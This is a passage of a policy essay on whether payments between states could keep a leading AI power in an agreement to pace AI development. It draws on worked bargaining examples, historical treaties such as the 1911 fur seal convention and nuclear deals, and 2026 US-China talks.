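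How much a payment encourages racing depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the laggards in the earlier example, with a prize of 300 and a 0.5 risk of disaster, are treated as a single rival. If the leader defects, it gets 130 and the rival gets 5, so being ahead is worth 125. If the leader stays for the minimum payment of 30, it gets 130 and the rival gets 30, so being ahead is worth 100. Racing is then less attractive than it would be with no agreement. If the payment is above 42.5, being ahead is worth more than 125, and racing is more attractive than it would be with no agreement.

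The result is worse if the leader is bluffing. A leader that would have complied without payment gets 100 and its rival gets 60, a difference of 40. If the leader extracts 30 from its rival, the difference rises to 100, and every state watching learns that threats can win payments.

One reply is to fix the payment before anyone knows who will lead. The leader then can't raise its price when the trigger fires, and states that don't know whether they will pay or receive have a reason to choose a moderate sum. But if the money goes to whoever is ahead, states will still compete to be ahead. The United States also already knows it is the likely recipient. And a sum fixed early may be wrong by the time the trigger fires. In the worked example, the leader's price rose from 0 to 120 when the prize doubled.

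The agreement could instead base payments on something that racing can't change, such as the number of chips each state owned on a date before negotiations began. Climate economists have tested similar rules, which favour states according to their existing emissions. Sælen cites one simulation in which such rules produced stable agreements and fairer rules didn't, and another in which they did worse than no payments. For AI, a fixed date would remove the reward for racing after that date, but not for racing before it. A state that took the lead later would also receive too little to stay.

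Penalties lower the payment the leader needs without making the lead more valuable, so laggards worried about moral hazard should rely on penalties as far as their threats are credible.

### How well the theory fits AI

The environmental models fit the risk of losing control of AI well, because every state would suffer if a leader lost control of its AI, much as every state suffers from a thinner ozone layer. Military dominance is different because the leader can keep it to itself, and the leader's gain is the other states' loss. The models therefore describe a government's choice less well the more it focuses on dominance rather than loss of control.

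These models also assume that a defector must keep dealing with the states it cheated. In the model by Kerr and colleagues, any breach ends cooperation for good. This threat works because a polluter is no stronger the year after it cheats, but a state that gained lasting dominance could ignore it. Sælen reports Finus's argument that payments increase the payers' leverage over recipients, who lose future payments if they defect, but dominance would weaken that leverage too.

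The AI case is easier in other respects. Much of the pessimism about treaties comes from the number of states involved. Barrett notes that two sufficiently patient states can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, but that this becomes harder with three or more. An agreement that depended only on the United States and China would avoid this problem, although the problem would return if several laggards had to share the cost of the side payments.

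Models of conflict between two parties may therefore be a better guide. *Can money buy peace?* (Kim and Kim, 2025) models a payment that both rewards peaceful behaviour and signals the payer's intentions to a rival that can't observe them. The payment works best when the two parties are alike. If one responds to a build-up by building more and the other responds by holding back, the payment may fail to prevent a conflict. A leader and a laggard could easily differ in this way, since a laggard with no hope of catching up may abandon a race that the leader would speed up.

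AI has the same asymmetry that made payments effective in the environmental models, except that the rich and powerful state would receive the payments. The laggards have the most to lose from an unrestrained leader, as high-damage states do from pollution. In those models, only one or two high-damage states pay. This suggests that China would be the main payer for AI, perhaps with the European Union, and that the payment would consist of things the United States can't easily get elsewhere.

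## States that were paid to give something up

For more than a century, governments have paid each other to stop doing profitable or dangerous things. Some of these bargains lasted decades and others collapsed within a few years.

When a deal that pays a state to give something up fails, the payment may have been too small, the payer may have stopped paying, or the recipient may have cheated. A larger payment would help only in the first case. The remedy for cheating is better verification, and a payer that struggles to keep a small promise is even less likely to keep a large one.

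### Fur seals in the North Pacific

Fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore in summer to breed on a few islands. In 1911, by far the largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which belonged to the United States. Russia and Japan owned islands with smaller herds.

Hunters on land could kill surplus males without harming the herd, because one male breeds with many females. Hunters at sea killed any seal they could reach. They lost many of the animals they shot, and when they killed a mother, her pup starved on the beach. *Fur Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, 1786-1965* (Riley, 1967) reports that hunters at sea took almost a million skins between 1868 and 1909. By 1910, the Pribilof herd had fallen below 150,000, down from at least 2.5 million when Russian sailors found the islands in 1786.

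The United States and Russia had already banned their own citizens from sealing at sea, so the remaining hunters were mainly Canadian and Japanese. The four powers (Great Britain negotiated for Canada) agreed to end the practice in the 1911 *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. In return, the states that owned the herds promised the others fixed shares of the skins they took on land each year:

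| Owner of the herd | Shares it promised |
|---|---|
| United States | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan |
| Russia | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan |
| Japan | 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia |
| Great Britain, if a herd ever settled on its shores | 10% each to the United States, Japan and Russia |

The American and Russian shares were the side payment. The owners handed over the skins at the end of each season, so the payment followed compliance. The percentages applied to value as well as number, which prevented an owner from keeping the best skins for itself.

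The United States insisted on its right to stop all killing on land, which would have left Great Britain and Japan with no skins to share. It therefore paid each of them $200,000 when the convention took effect, and would recover the money later by keeping some of their skins. It also promised each of them at least 1,000 skins in any year of commercial killing and $10,000 in any year without it, unless the herd fell below 100,000. These terms soon mattered, because Congress suspended commercial killing for five years in August 1912.

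Leaving the treaty did not pay, partly because the shares became more valuable as the herd recovered. Riley's figures show that all the fleets together took about 12,100 skins from the Pribilof herd at sea in 1910. In 1940, the harvest on land was about 65,300 skins, so Canada and Japan each earned a 15% share of about 9,800 skins, or about four-fifths of the 1910 catch, without sending out any ships.

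A state that left would also have struggled to sell its catch. The members closed their ports to sealing ships and banned imports of skins from the protected herds unless the herd's owner had certified them. This shut a defector out of the American market and London, whose prices the convention used to value skins. It also discouraged states outside the treaty from starting to hunt. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* lists this among the reasons the treaty succeeded. Cheating was hard to hide because sealing ships operated in the open, and any member's navy could seize a ship that broke the ban.

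As the herd grew, so did the temptation to defect, because anyone who resumed hunting at sea stood to gain more. A fixed payment would have become less effective each year, but a percentage of the harvest rose with the temptation. It would also grow during a pause in AI development.

The bargain came 18 years after the first international ruling on the dispute. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, describes a tentative deal in 1898 that would reportedly have given Great Britain a large interest in the American herd and at least $500,000. The deal failed because negotiators had linked it to a dispute over the Alaskan boundary that they couldn't settle.

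Great Britain later demanded compensation for the Canadian sealers' losses. The United States refused to pay for ending a business that, in its view, was no longer profitable and would soon have destroyed itself. The advance on future skins gave Great Britain money without requiring the United States to concede that it owed compensation. In the official statement released at the signing, the negotiators called the advance "in effect merely a loan".

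The delay also increased the number of states that the United States had to pay. Japanese ships began hunting the American herd in 1901, and soon 30 to 50 came each year. A deal with Canada alone would then have been useless, and Japan expected the same compensation as Canada.

Japan gave notice in October 1940, and the convention ended a year later, after 30 years. In the note that Grew, the American ambassador, sent to Washington, Japan proposed a new agreement that would allow hunting at sea, end the sharing of skins and set the total number of seals at 850,000 (Grew, 1940, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). Grew had no firm explanation for Japan's decision. In June 1941, he suggested that Japan might be retaliating for the American cancellation of a trade treaty, or hoping for large profits from the recovered herds. But he noted that Japan had wanted changes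 for many years, and he doubted that sealing at sea would earn much without the American market.

Japan left even though its share of the skins had never been larger, and neither default nor cheating explains its departure. Perhaps no share would have kept it in, since Japan and the United States were at war by the end of 1941. The United States and Canada continued to protect the herd, and in 1957 they signed a similar convention with Japan and the Soviet Union.

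### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Multilateral Fund, which members of the Montreal Protocol created in 1990, pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer members planned to contribute $160 million over the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. The richer members have since contributed several billion dollars.

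The fund pays for individual projects that are costly to reverse. For example, a refrigerator factory converted with the fund's money could return to the old chemicals only at further expense.

The fund works alongside a threat to restrict trade. Barrett explains that the threat was credible because, without restrictions, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, so members had their own reasons to carry it out. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members implied that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to make it comply.

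Recipients have sometimes cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had accepted money from the fund to close its CFC industry. Emissions fell again after the discovery, and the treaty survived, partly because anyone can measure the gas in the air.

### North Korea's reactors

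In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze its production of plutonium, which can fuel nuclear weapons. It shut down a 5-megawatt reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it was to receive two 1,000-megawatt reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, the first by 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the project was complete. Japan and South Korea were to finance the reactors, and the United States contributed the most towards the oil.

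The payment was generous as a source of energy, since the new reactors would have had about eight times the capacity of the three that North Korea gave up. But it left the hardest steps until late. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* sets out the order:

1. North Korea would submit to full inspections once a significant part of the reactor project was complete.
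2. It would send its spent fuel abroad when nuclear components for the first new reactor began to arrive.
3. It would dismantle the old reactors before the second new one was complete.

Until the later steps of the schedule, North Korea could restart nearly everything it had stopped. This protected it from giving up its programme and getting nothing in return, but each delay in payment also delayed the inspections that could have reassured the other side.

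Builders broke ground only in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. By then, the first reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2002) called the pace of implementation "very slow". The agreement collapsed in autumn 2002, and the United States and North Korea gave different accounts of why.

The United States accused North Korea of cheating. In a State Department press statement, *North Korean Nuclear Program*, Boucher (2002) said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. An American envoy had told the officials that the programme had been under way for several years. The United States, Japan and South Korea jointly called it a violation of the Agreed Framework.

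North Korea said that the United States had not delivered what it had promised. In a statement of October 25, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, the North Korean foreign ministry complained that after eight years only the site for the reactors had been prepared. It also complained that the United States had kept its economic sanctions, named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", and listed it as a possible target for nuclear attack. The ministry said that the United States had presented no evidence of an enrichment programme.

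Each account has a weakness. The October statement said that the United States had kept none of the framework's four articles, but the ministry's next statement, in the Acronym Institute's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002), conceded that the United States had kept its promise of oil until shipments stopped in November. North Korea later admitted to the enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association. If the programme was already several years old, the "axis of evil" speech of January 2002 can't explain why it began.

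The American account leaves out the reactor delays and the choice Washington made when it learned of the enrichment programme. The United States could have demanded an end to enrichment while keeping the freeze on plutonium. But some officials already wanted to abandon the agreement, and John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later described the intelligence as "the hammer I had been looking for".

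Both sides therefore broke the bargain, and it is unclear whether earlier delivery would have prevented the cheating. The payment may also have been the wrong kind, since more oil would not have met North Korea's demand for security. In its October statement, North Korea asked for a non-aggression treaty, recognition of its sovereignty and freedom to develop its economy.

North Korea announced in December 2002 that it would restart the frozen facilities. It expelled the inspectors that month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017. The freeze had nonetheless kept the facilities shut for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without it, North Korea could already have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons.

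### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine had the weapons but would have needed time and money to make them usable. Ukraine therefore gave up less by surrendering them than it would have if they had been ready to use.

The United States, Russia and Ukraine settled the main terms in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first exchange, over ten months, Ukraine was to transfer at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help with dismantling. It also advanced Russia $60 million towards the fuel, out of what it would later pay for Russian uranium.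 As in the seal treaty, an advance made the early stages possible, and much of the payment's value came from what was given up. In this case, the uranium in the warheads could be diluted into reactor fuel.

Ukraine also wanted security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They called these promises assurances, not guarantees, and did not commit to defending Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

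Ukraine received the fuel and money in stages while it still held some of the warheads, but the assurances had to last indefinitely after it had given up the last of them. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine could not take the warheads back.

Russia denies breaking its promise. In 2014, President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the memorandum only barred Russia from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine. But the text separately forbids the use of force and makes no exception for a change of government. The United States and Britain maintain that they kept their promises, which did not include fighting for Ukraine.

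Ukraine kept its side of the deal and received the payments that had a delivery date. Russia later broke the most valuable part, its promise not to attack. Arguably, the deal also offered Ukraine too little from the start, because a promise that no other state has to defend is worth much less than a guarantee. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their warheads in return for similar assurances, and Russia has invaded neither country, so such promises don't always fail. Their value depends on whether the stronger state later has a reason to break them.

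### Iran's enrichment programme

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal (formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% usually used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it.

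Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The relief began in January 2016, after International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors confirmed these steps. Rebuilding the reactor would have been slow, but Iran could reinstall centrifuges and enrich more uranium.

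Under the earlier definition, sanctions relief is a side payment only if the sanctions would have existed without the agreement. Many of these sanctions were a response to Iran's nuclear programme, so lifting them was partly the removal of a penalty rather than a payment. The distinction makes little difference to Iran's incentives, since Iran was better off with the relief either way. But it helps explain why the relief was so easy to withdraw, since the United States only had to enforce its sanctions again.

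The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the Trump administration argued that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Other critics thought that Iran might still be able to cheat despite the monitoring. Iran replied that it had kept to the deal, and inspectors' reports supported this. It continued to comply at first, but did so less as American sanctions intensified.

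The immediate cause was therefore that the United States stopped providing sanctions relief. Iran had complained in 2016 that the relief was too small in practice, because foreign banks still feared American penalties, but it had stayed in the deal. The American objections were mostly that the deal secured too little, which is a reason to negotiate a different deal but not evidence that Iran broke this one.

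The deal protected the payers better than the recipient. If Iran broke the limits, any of the other parties could start a "snapback" procedure that restored United Nations sanctions, and no state could veto it. If the United States broke its promise, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying. The European governments tried to keep trade going, but most large companies valued the American market more than the Iranian one.

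By 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure to restore the UN sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

### Why the payments stopped

More money would probably not have saved any of the three security bargains. The payer failed to deliver an important part of each, and only North Korea clearly cheated while its bargain was in force.

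Princeton SPIA reports Kapstein's condition that a side payment must not cost too much. The seal treaty easily met it because the owners paid in skins they would not have had if hunting at sea had continued. Even after paying, they were better off than before. North Korea's freeze brought the United States no such income, and Congress had to find money for the fuel oil each year.

American politics made the payments harder to sustain. President Clinton's administration negotiated the Agreed Framework and President George W. Bush's abandoned it, and President Trump's left the Iran deal that President Obama's had negotiated. The Senate had approved neither as a treaty, although it had approved the seal convention. Two cases can't prove that Senate approval would have kept the United States in these deals, but they show how easily a new president can end a payment that the previous one promised.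 This matters most for benefit-sharing, in which the United States would be making the promise.

The timing of the payments did not determine whether the deals lasted. North Korea kept the ability to restart its programme until it received its main payment, and did restart when the deal collapsed. Iran gave up much of its programme before it was paid, and the United States then withdrew the payment. Ukraine gave up all the nuclear weapons on its territory and depended on a promise with no end date. Each schedule reduced one side's risk by increasing the other's. The seal treaty avoided this by exchanging each year's restraint for a share of that year's skins, so neither side risked much by trusting the other for another season.

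### Whether any recipient was a leader

None of the recipients in the security cases was the leading power in nuclear technology. The other cases are also poor matches for a state that is far ahead in AI:

| Recipient | Position in what it gave up | Could it restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | Main hunters at sea, but owned few or none of the seals | Yes, by sending out ships |
| Developing countries under the Montreal Protocol | Mostly smaller producers and users than the rich countries | Yes, but at a cost |
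| North Korea | Decades behind the nuclear powers | Yes |
| Ukraine | Large arsenal, but no control of the launch codes | No, after 1996 |
| Iran | No nuclear weapons | Yes, over months or years |

Canada and Japan come closest to the position of a leading AI state, since they led in the activity that the treaty banned. But their lead gave them no power over the other members, and the industry was destroying the animals it depended on, so the prize for defecting was small and shrinking when they signed. A leading AI state would have to decide whether to defect when the prize had just become larger than ever.

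In the nuclear cases, the United States, alone or with other powerful states, paid a weaker state not to acquire or keep a weapon that the United States already had. A payment to an AI leader would go in the opposite direction, from weaker states to a stronger one. The payers in the nuclear cases were much richer than the recipients and could also threaten them with sanctions or force. Laggards trying to keep the United States in an AI agreement would have less of an advantage in wealth and less power to threaten it.

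The success of payments to weak states is therefore only limited evidence that a leader would accept one. These cases also give little indication of how large the payment would have to be, except that it would probably be larger, because a state with a prospect of dominance has more to give up than one hoping for a basic deterrent.

The failures are more informative, though they also differ from a leader's situation. Like Iran, a leader would have reason to fear that a new government might cancel its payments. But it would be less exposed than Ukraine if it could respond to a default by resuming development. That protection would weaken if the agreement required it to destroy its chips, or if the laggards caught up during the pause. The leader might therefore refuse the irreversible steps that would best reassure the other states.

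In 1993, when Russia had more nuclear warheads than any other state, the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel made from about 500 tonnes of Russia's weapons uranium. Russia diluted the uranium before shipping it, which made it very hard to turn back into weapons, and was paid as the fuel arrived. It completed the deliveries in 2013. But the uranium came from warheads that Russia was already retiring, and it kept thousands of others, so the sale did not require Russia to give up its position as a leading nuclear power.

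## What the United States and China could trade for restraint

An agreement to restrain AI would depend mainly on the United States and China. China would be the state most likely to pay the United States to stay in the agreement, but if the agreement kept the United States ahead, China might itself demand payment for accepting second place.

### The talks of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to produce best practices for keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. China also promised to buy American soybeans, energy and aircraft (Asia Times, 2026).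 These purchases did not pay for restraint on AI, because the United States had not promised any.

In Washington, the two governments agreed that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and meet again by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency, lists these measures separately from a reciprocal tariff cut and does not link them to it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

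The results of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 are less certain. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told an interviewer the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even a binding version would restrict only military use of AI, so both countries could keep developing it as fast as they liked. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

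None of these accounts mentions compensation for restraint. The governments may have discussed it privately, but neither had publicly offered to slow its AI development, so there was little to compensate. On September 8, Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the think tank report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

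That objection would disappear if China did pause. But in November, Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese promise to pause too would address that concern only if the agreement preserved the American lead.

### What China could offer

The simplest offer would be for China to stop when the United States stops. This mutual restraint involves no payment, so it would not be enough for a leader that wanted to extend its lead.

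China could also offer to accept limits that don't apply to the United States. For instance, it could stop releasing the weights of its most capable models while American companies remained free to release theirs. That would be a large concession, because China relies on open models to spread its technology at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attack on its competitiveness.

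Chinese purchases of American goods are closer to a cash payment. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought farm trade was easier to settle than chips and could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

The planned tariff cuts are small compared with what a pause might cost. They cover about $30 billion of goods in each direction. If China cut its tariffs on $30 billion of American goods by 20 percentage points, the saving would be $6 billion a year. At that rate, it would take 50 years to offset a loss of $300 billion, which is a tenth of the largest technology companies' spending commitments. Most of the benefit would also go to farmers and manufacturers, while AI companies and their investors would bear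 the losses from a pause. The trade truce is also a poor basis for payments that have to continue for years, because in September the governments extended it only to January 10, 2027.

China could compensate part of the AI industry directly by buying its chips. In January, the Trump administration lifted its ban on selling China Nvidia's H200, an advanced but not top-tier chip. The Washington Times reported that sales would carry a 25% export tax, so both Nvidia and the US Treasury would gain. But by May no sale was final, and in November Bessent still described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. Large orders would also reduce the US lead by helping China catch up.

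A guaranteed supply of critical minerals would be a stronger offer. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has already withheld critical minerals and magnets to put pressure on the United States. China could stop this side payment as soon as the United States defected, so the United States would probably look for other suppliers, and the guarantee would lose value as it found them.

Help with other disputes is harder to use as payment because China has already promised some of it. Xinhua's list includes joint work against the drug trade and an understanding that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. China would have to offer more than this, and the United States would have to believe that China would not have provided the extra help anyway.

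### What the United States could offer

Because the United States can't safely slow down alone, it may have to offer China something in return for restraint. An obvious offer is to relax American export controls on computer chips. Those controls predate any AI agreement, so relaxing them would be a real gain for China.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under two US policies. Under the first, the United States makes deals with China and rents it computing power through American cloud companies. Under the second, it enforces strict controls and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

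| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make deals | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

If China's own chip production grows quickly, access to American chips reduces the American advantage in 2030 only from 5 times to 3 times. If production grows slowly, access reduces the advantage from 17 times to 5 times. Chips would therefore be worth most to China when selling them would reduce the American lead the most. Selling chips shares power with China, so the United States can't offer them as it would offer money.

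Power-sharing could still help keep the leader in the agreement. A smaller lead makes the United States less likely to win a race, which reduces the value of defecting. But it also gives China a better chance of winning, which makes defection more tempting for China.

Renting computing power to China would suit an agreement better than exporting chips, because the United States could cut off rented access if China defected, whereas exported chips would stay in China. Beijing may dislike renting because of that possible cutoff, since it wants to depend less on American technology.

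Ending arms sales to Taiwan would be a more dangerous concession. Trump has called the sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). China would value a permanent end to the sales, but this would harm Taiwan, which would not have agreed to the deal.

The United States would give up much less by recognizing China as an equal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) already describes a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". If Beijing mainly wants status, more language of this kind could be an easy concession.

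Applying the same rule to both countries would have larger effects, which depend on the rule. If both accepted the same ceiling on capability, set at the American level when the agreement is triggered, China could keep developing until it reached parity. The AI Futures forecasters estimate that catching up would take China about a year. If both countries instead had to stop where they were, the agreement would protect the American lead.

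### Whether to buy safety with chips

Most American specialists who support talks with China oppose trading chips for safety. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment just before the Beijing summit, cites the 2024 Geneva talks as a warning. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted, and the talks achieved little. Singer rejects "chips for safety" and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He proposes that the two countries discuss how to test models for extreme risks.

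Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argues that such a purchase would fail because making AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, and a government that works on it only to get chips will do it badly. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and shares some of what it learns.

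This is a good argument against paying for safety research, whose quality is hard to check, but a weaker one against paying a state to stop a large training run. A reluctant government can switch off a data centre as completely as an enthusiastic one, provided inspectors can confirm it. North Korea, for example, kept its reactors frozen for eight years without giving up its interest in nuclear weapons.

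MacCarthy and Schonander also reject any exchange of chips for limits. Their model for a mutual understanding is the 2024 declaration by President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides already wanted this policy, so they only had to negotiate the announcement. A leading state that wanted to continue past the trigger, however, would have to give something up.

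The relative-power objection applies even if China keeps its promises. Atkinson (2026), in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, argues that Washington should ask whether a deal strengthens the industries behind China's national power, especially relative to America's. Selling chips to China fails that test. Chinese purchases of soybeans pass, which may be why they are easier to agree on, but they also do less to change either country's decisions about AI.

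Friedman is more open to a limited exchange. His essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists conditional relief from export controls among several measures that could be worthwhile as part of a gradual agreement with narrow duties and reversible concessions. Such an agreement would limit each side's losses if the other cheated, but small concessions would secure little restraint.

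The Center for American Progress proposes five first steps towards pacing, none of which involves payment:

1. Set up a channel for urgent safety concerns.
2. Define a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down.
3. Create a working group on pacing.
4. Declare that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI.
5. Issue a joint presidential statement on the risk of losing control.

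The September agreement included a channel and a date for further talks but did not define the threat. That definition would in effect be the trigger, and without it neither country can tell what it would get in return for a side payment.

### The threat to throttle trade

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. The threat is a penalty rather than a payment, meant to bring the laggard into the agreement. It would do nothing directly to stop the leader from defecting later.

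If the United States threatens to restrict chips, it must be willing to relax the restrictions once China agrees. This conflicts with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to sign. They may still slow China down enough for the United States to pace its own AI development without an agreement.

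A threat to restrict trade in general would be easier to withdraw but may be less effective. According to *Chips and Soybeans*, China depends less on the American market than it used to, so it is less vulnerable to tariffs. China could also retaliate by withholding minerals.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that pressure is already working. The Chinese advisers and AI researchers he met in Beijing complained first about export controls and then asked to talk about managing risk. He thinks the Geneva talks failed because the United States had no leverage. But Singer's account suggests that it had some, since the Chinese delegation came to get the controls lifted. The complaints show that the controls hurt, but not that China would accept limits to be rid of them.

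Throttling could also increase the payment needed to keep the leader in, because a weaker rival makes defection more attractive. In the earlier worked example, with a prize of 300 and a 0.5 risk of disaster, the leader needed 30 and the laggards would pay up to 55. Suppose throttling raises the prize to 330 and leaves the laggards with nothing if the leader defects. The leader then needs 45 and the laggards would pay up to 60. Although the laggards would pay more for a deal, the bargaining range shrinks from 25 to 15.

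### China's objection to second place

Chinese officials and commentators object most strongly when an American proposal combines a slowdown with measures to keep China behind. Amodei's September essay called for global coordination on the pace of AI, but it also called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China and promised that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap.

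A post by China's state broadcaster in early September set two conditions for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. The two sides must distinguish security threats from technological competition, and the United States must first show that any rules apply equally to its own companies. A triggered agreement could easily meet the second condition if its trigger stopped American companies first. The first condition is harder to meet, because a rule that prevents a dangerous race can also keep the trailing country from catching up.

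Chinese strategists have another reason for suspicion, which is historical. When Beall mentioned that American and Soviet nuclear coordination took more than a decade to develop, one of his Chinese counterparts replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

These statements are partly bargaining positions, and none specifies how long China would tolerate being behind. Goldstein and Salib's claim is about permanent second place, so China might accept a pause with an end date, or a ceiling it could reach, even if it would reject an indefinite freeze.

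### Which side wants a deal more

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes an agreement in which the United States and China open their AI research and computing power to inspection. It argues that China would join because American AI would otherwise leave it behind. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this because China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its leaders might not believe that an eight-month gap in AI threatens them.

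One of the scenario's authors replied in a comment that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the side ahead. The author accepted that China would have less reason to want one if it caught up or did not see the danger, but added that the United States would then be more likely to want a deal.

The worked example supports the general claim. Without throttling, the laggards gain 55 if the leader complies and the leader gives up 30, so the side that is behind should pay. But that result depends on the laggards valuing the agreement at 60. If China valued a frozen second place at only 20, it would pay at most 15, less than the leader's loss of 30, and there would be no deal. The claim is true of an agreement that restrains only the leader, but it can fail for one that also holds the laggard in place.

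Perceptions may matter as much as the real gap. Beall took his counterparts' interest in managing risk as a sign that American pressure was working. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead. If each government believes the other needs the agreement more, each will wait for the other to make an offer.

China may become willing to offer more for restraint as AI advances and falling behind looks more dangerous. But the leader would probably also have more to gain from staying ahead, so it would demand more in return. Friedman also doubts that greater awareness of the danger would be enough to secure an agreement. Chinese leaders could understand the risks fully and still prefer less capable AI under their own control to better AI that foreigners could inspect and restrict.

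Friedman's main objection is that verification can't create a bargaining range when one side rejects how the agreement divides the benefits. Time to catch up and access to American research would attract China, but Washington would probably refuse them. If the agreement preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. His argument is weaker if the two countries can trade something other than their positions in AI, because a side payment could in principle compensate whichever did worse.

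Which country has to compensate the other therefore depends on whether the agreement lets China catch up during the pause. If it does, China has to compensate the United States for the lost lead, probably with minerals and market access. If the agreement preserves the gap, the United States has to compensate China. Tariff relief on the present scale is too small for that, and supplying chips would close the gap. The United States would need to offer something valuable that leaves its lead intact, such as a share of the income from AI it has not yet built.

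## Promising laggards a share of the leader's future gains

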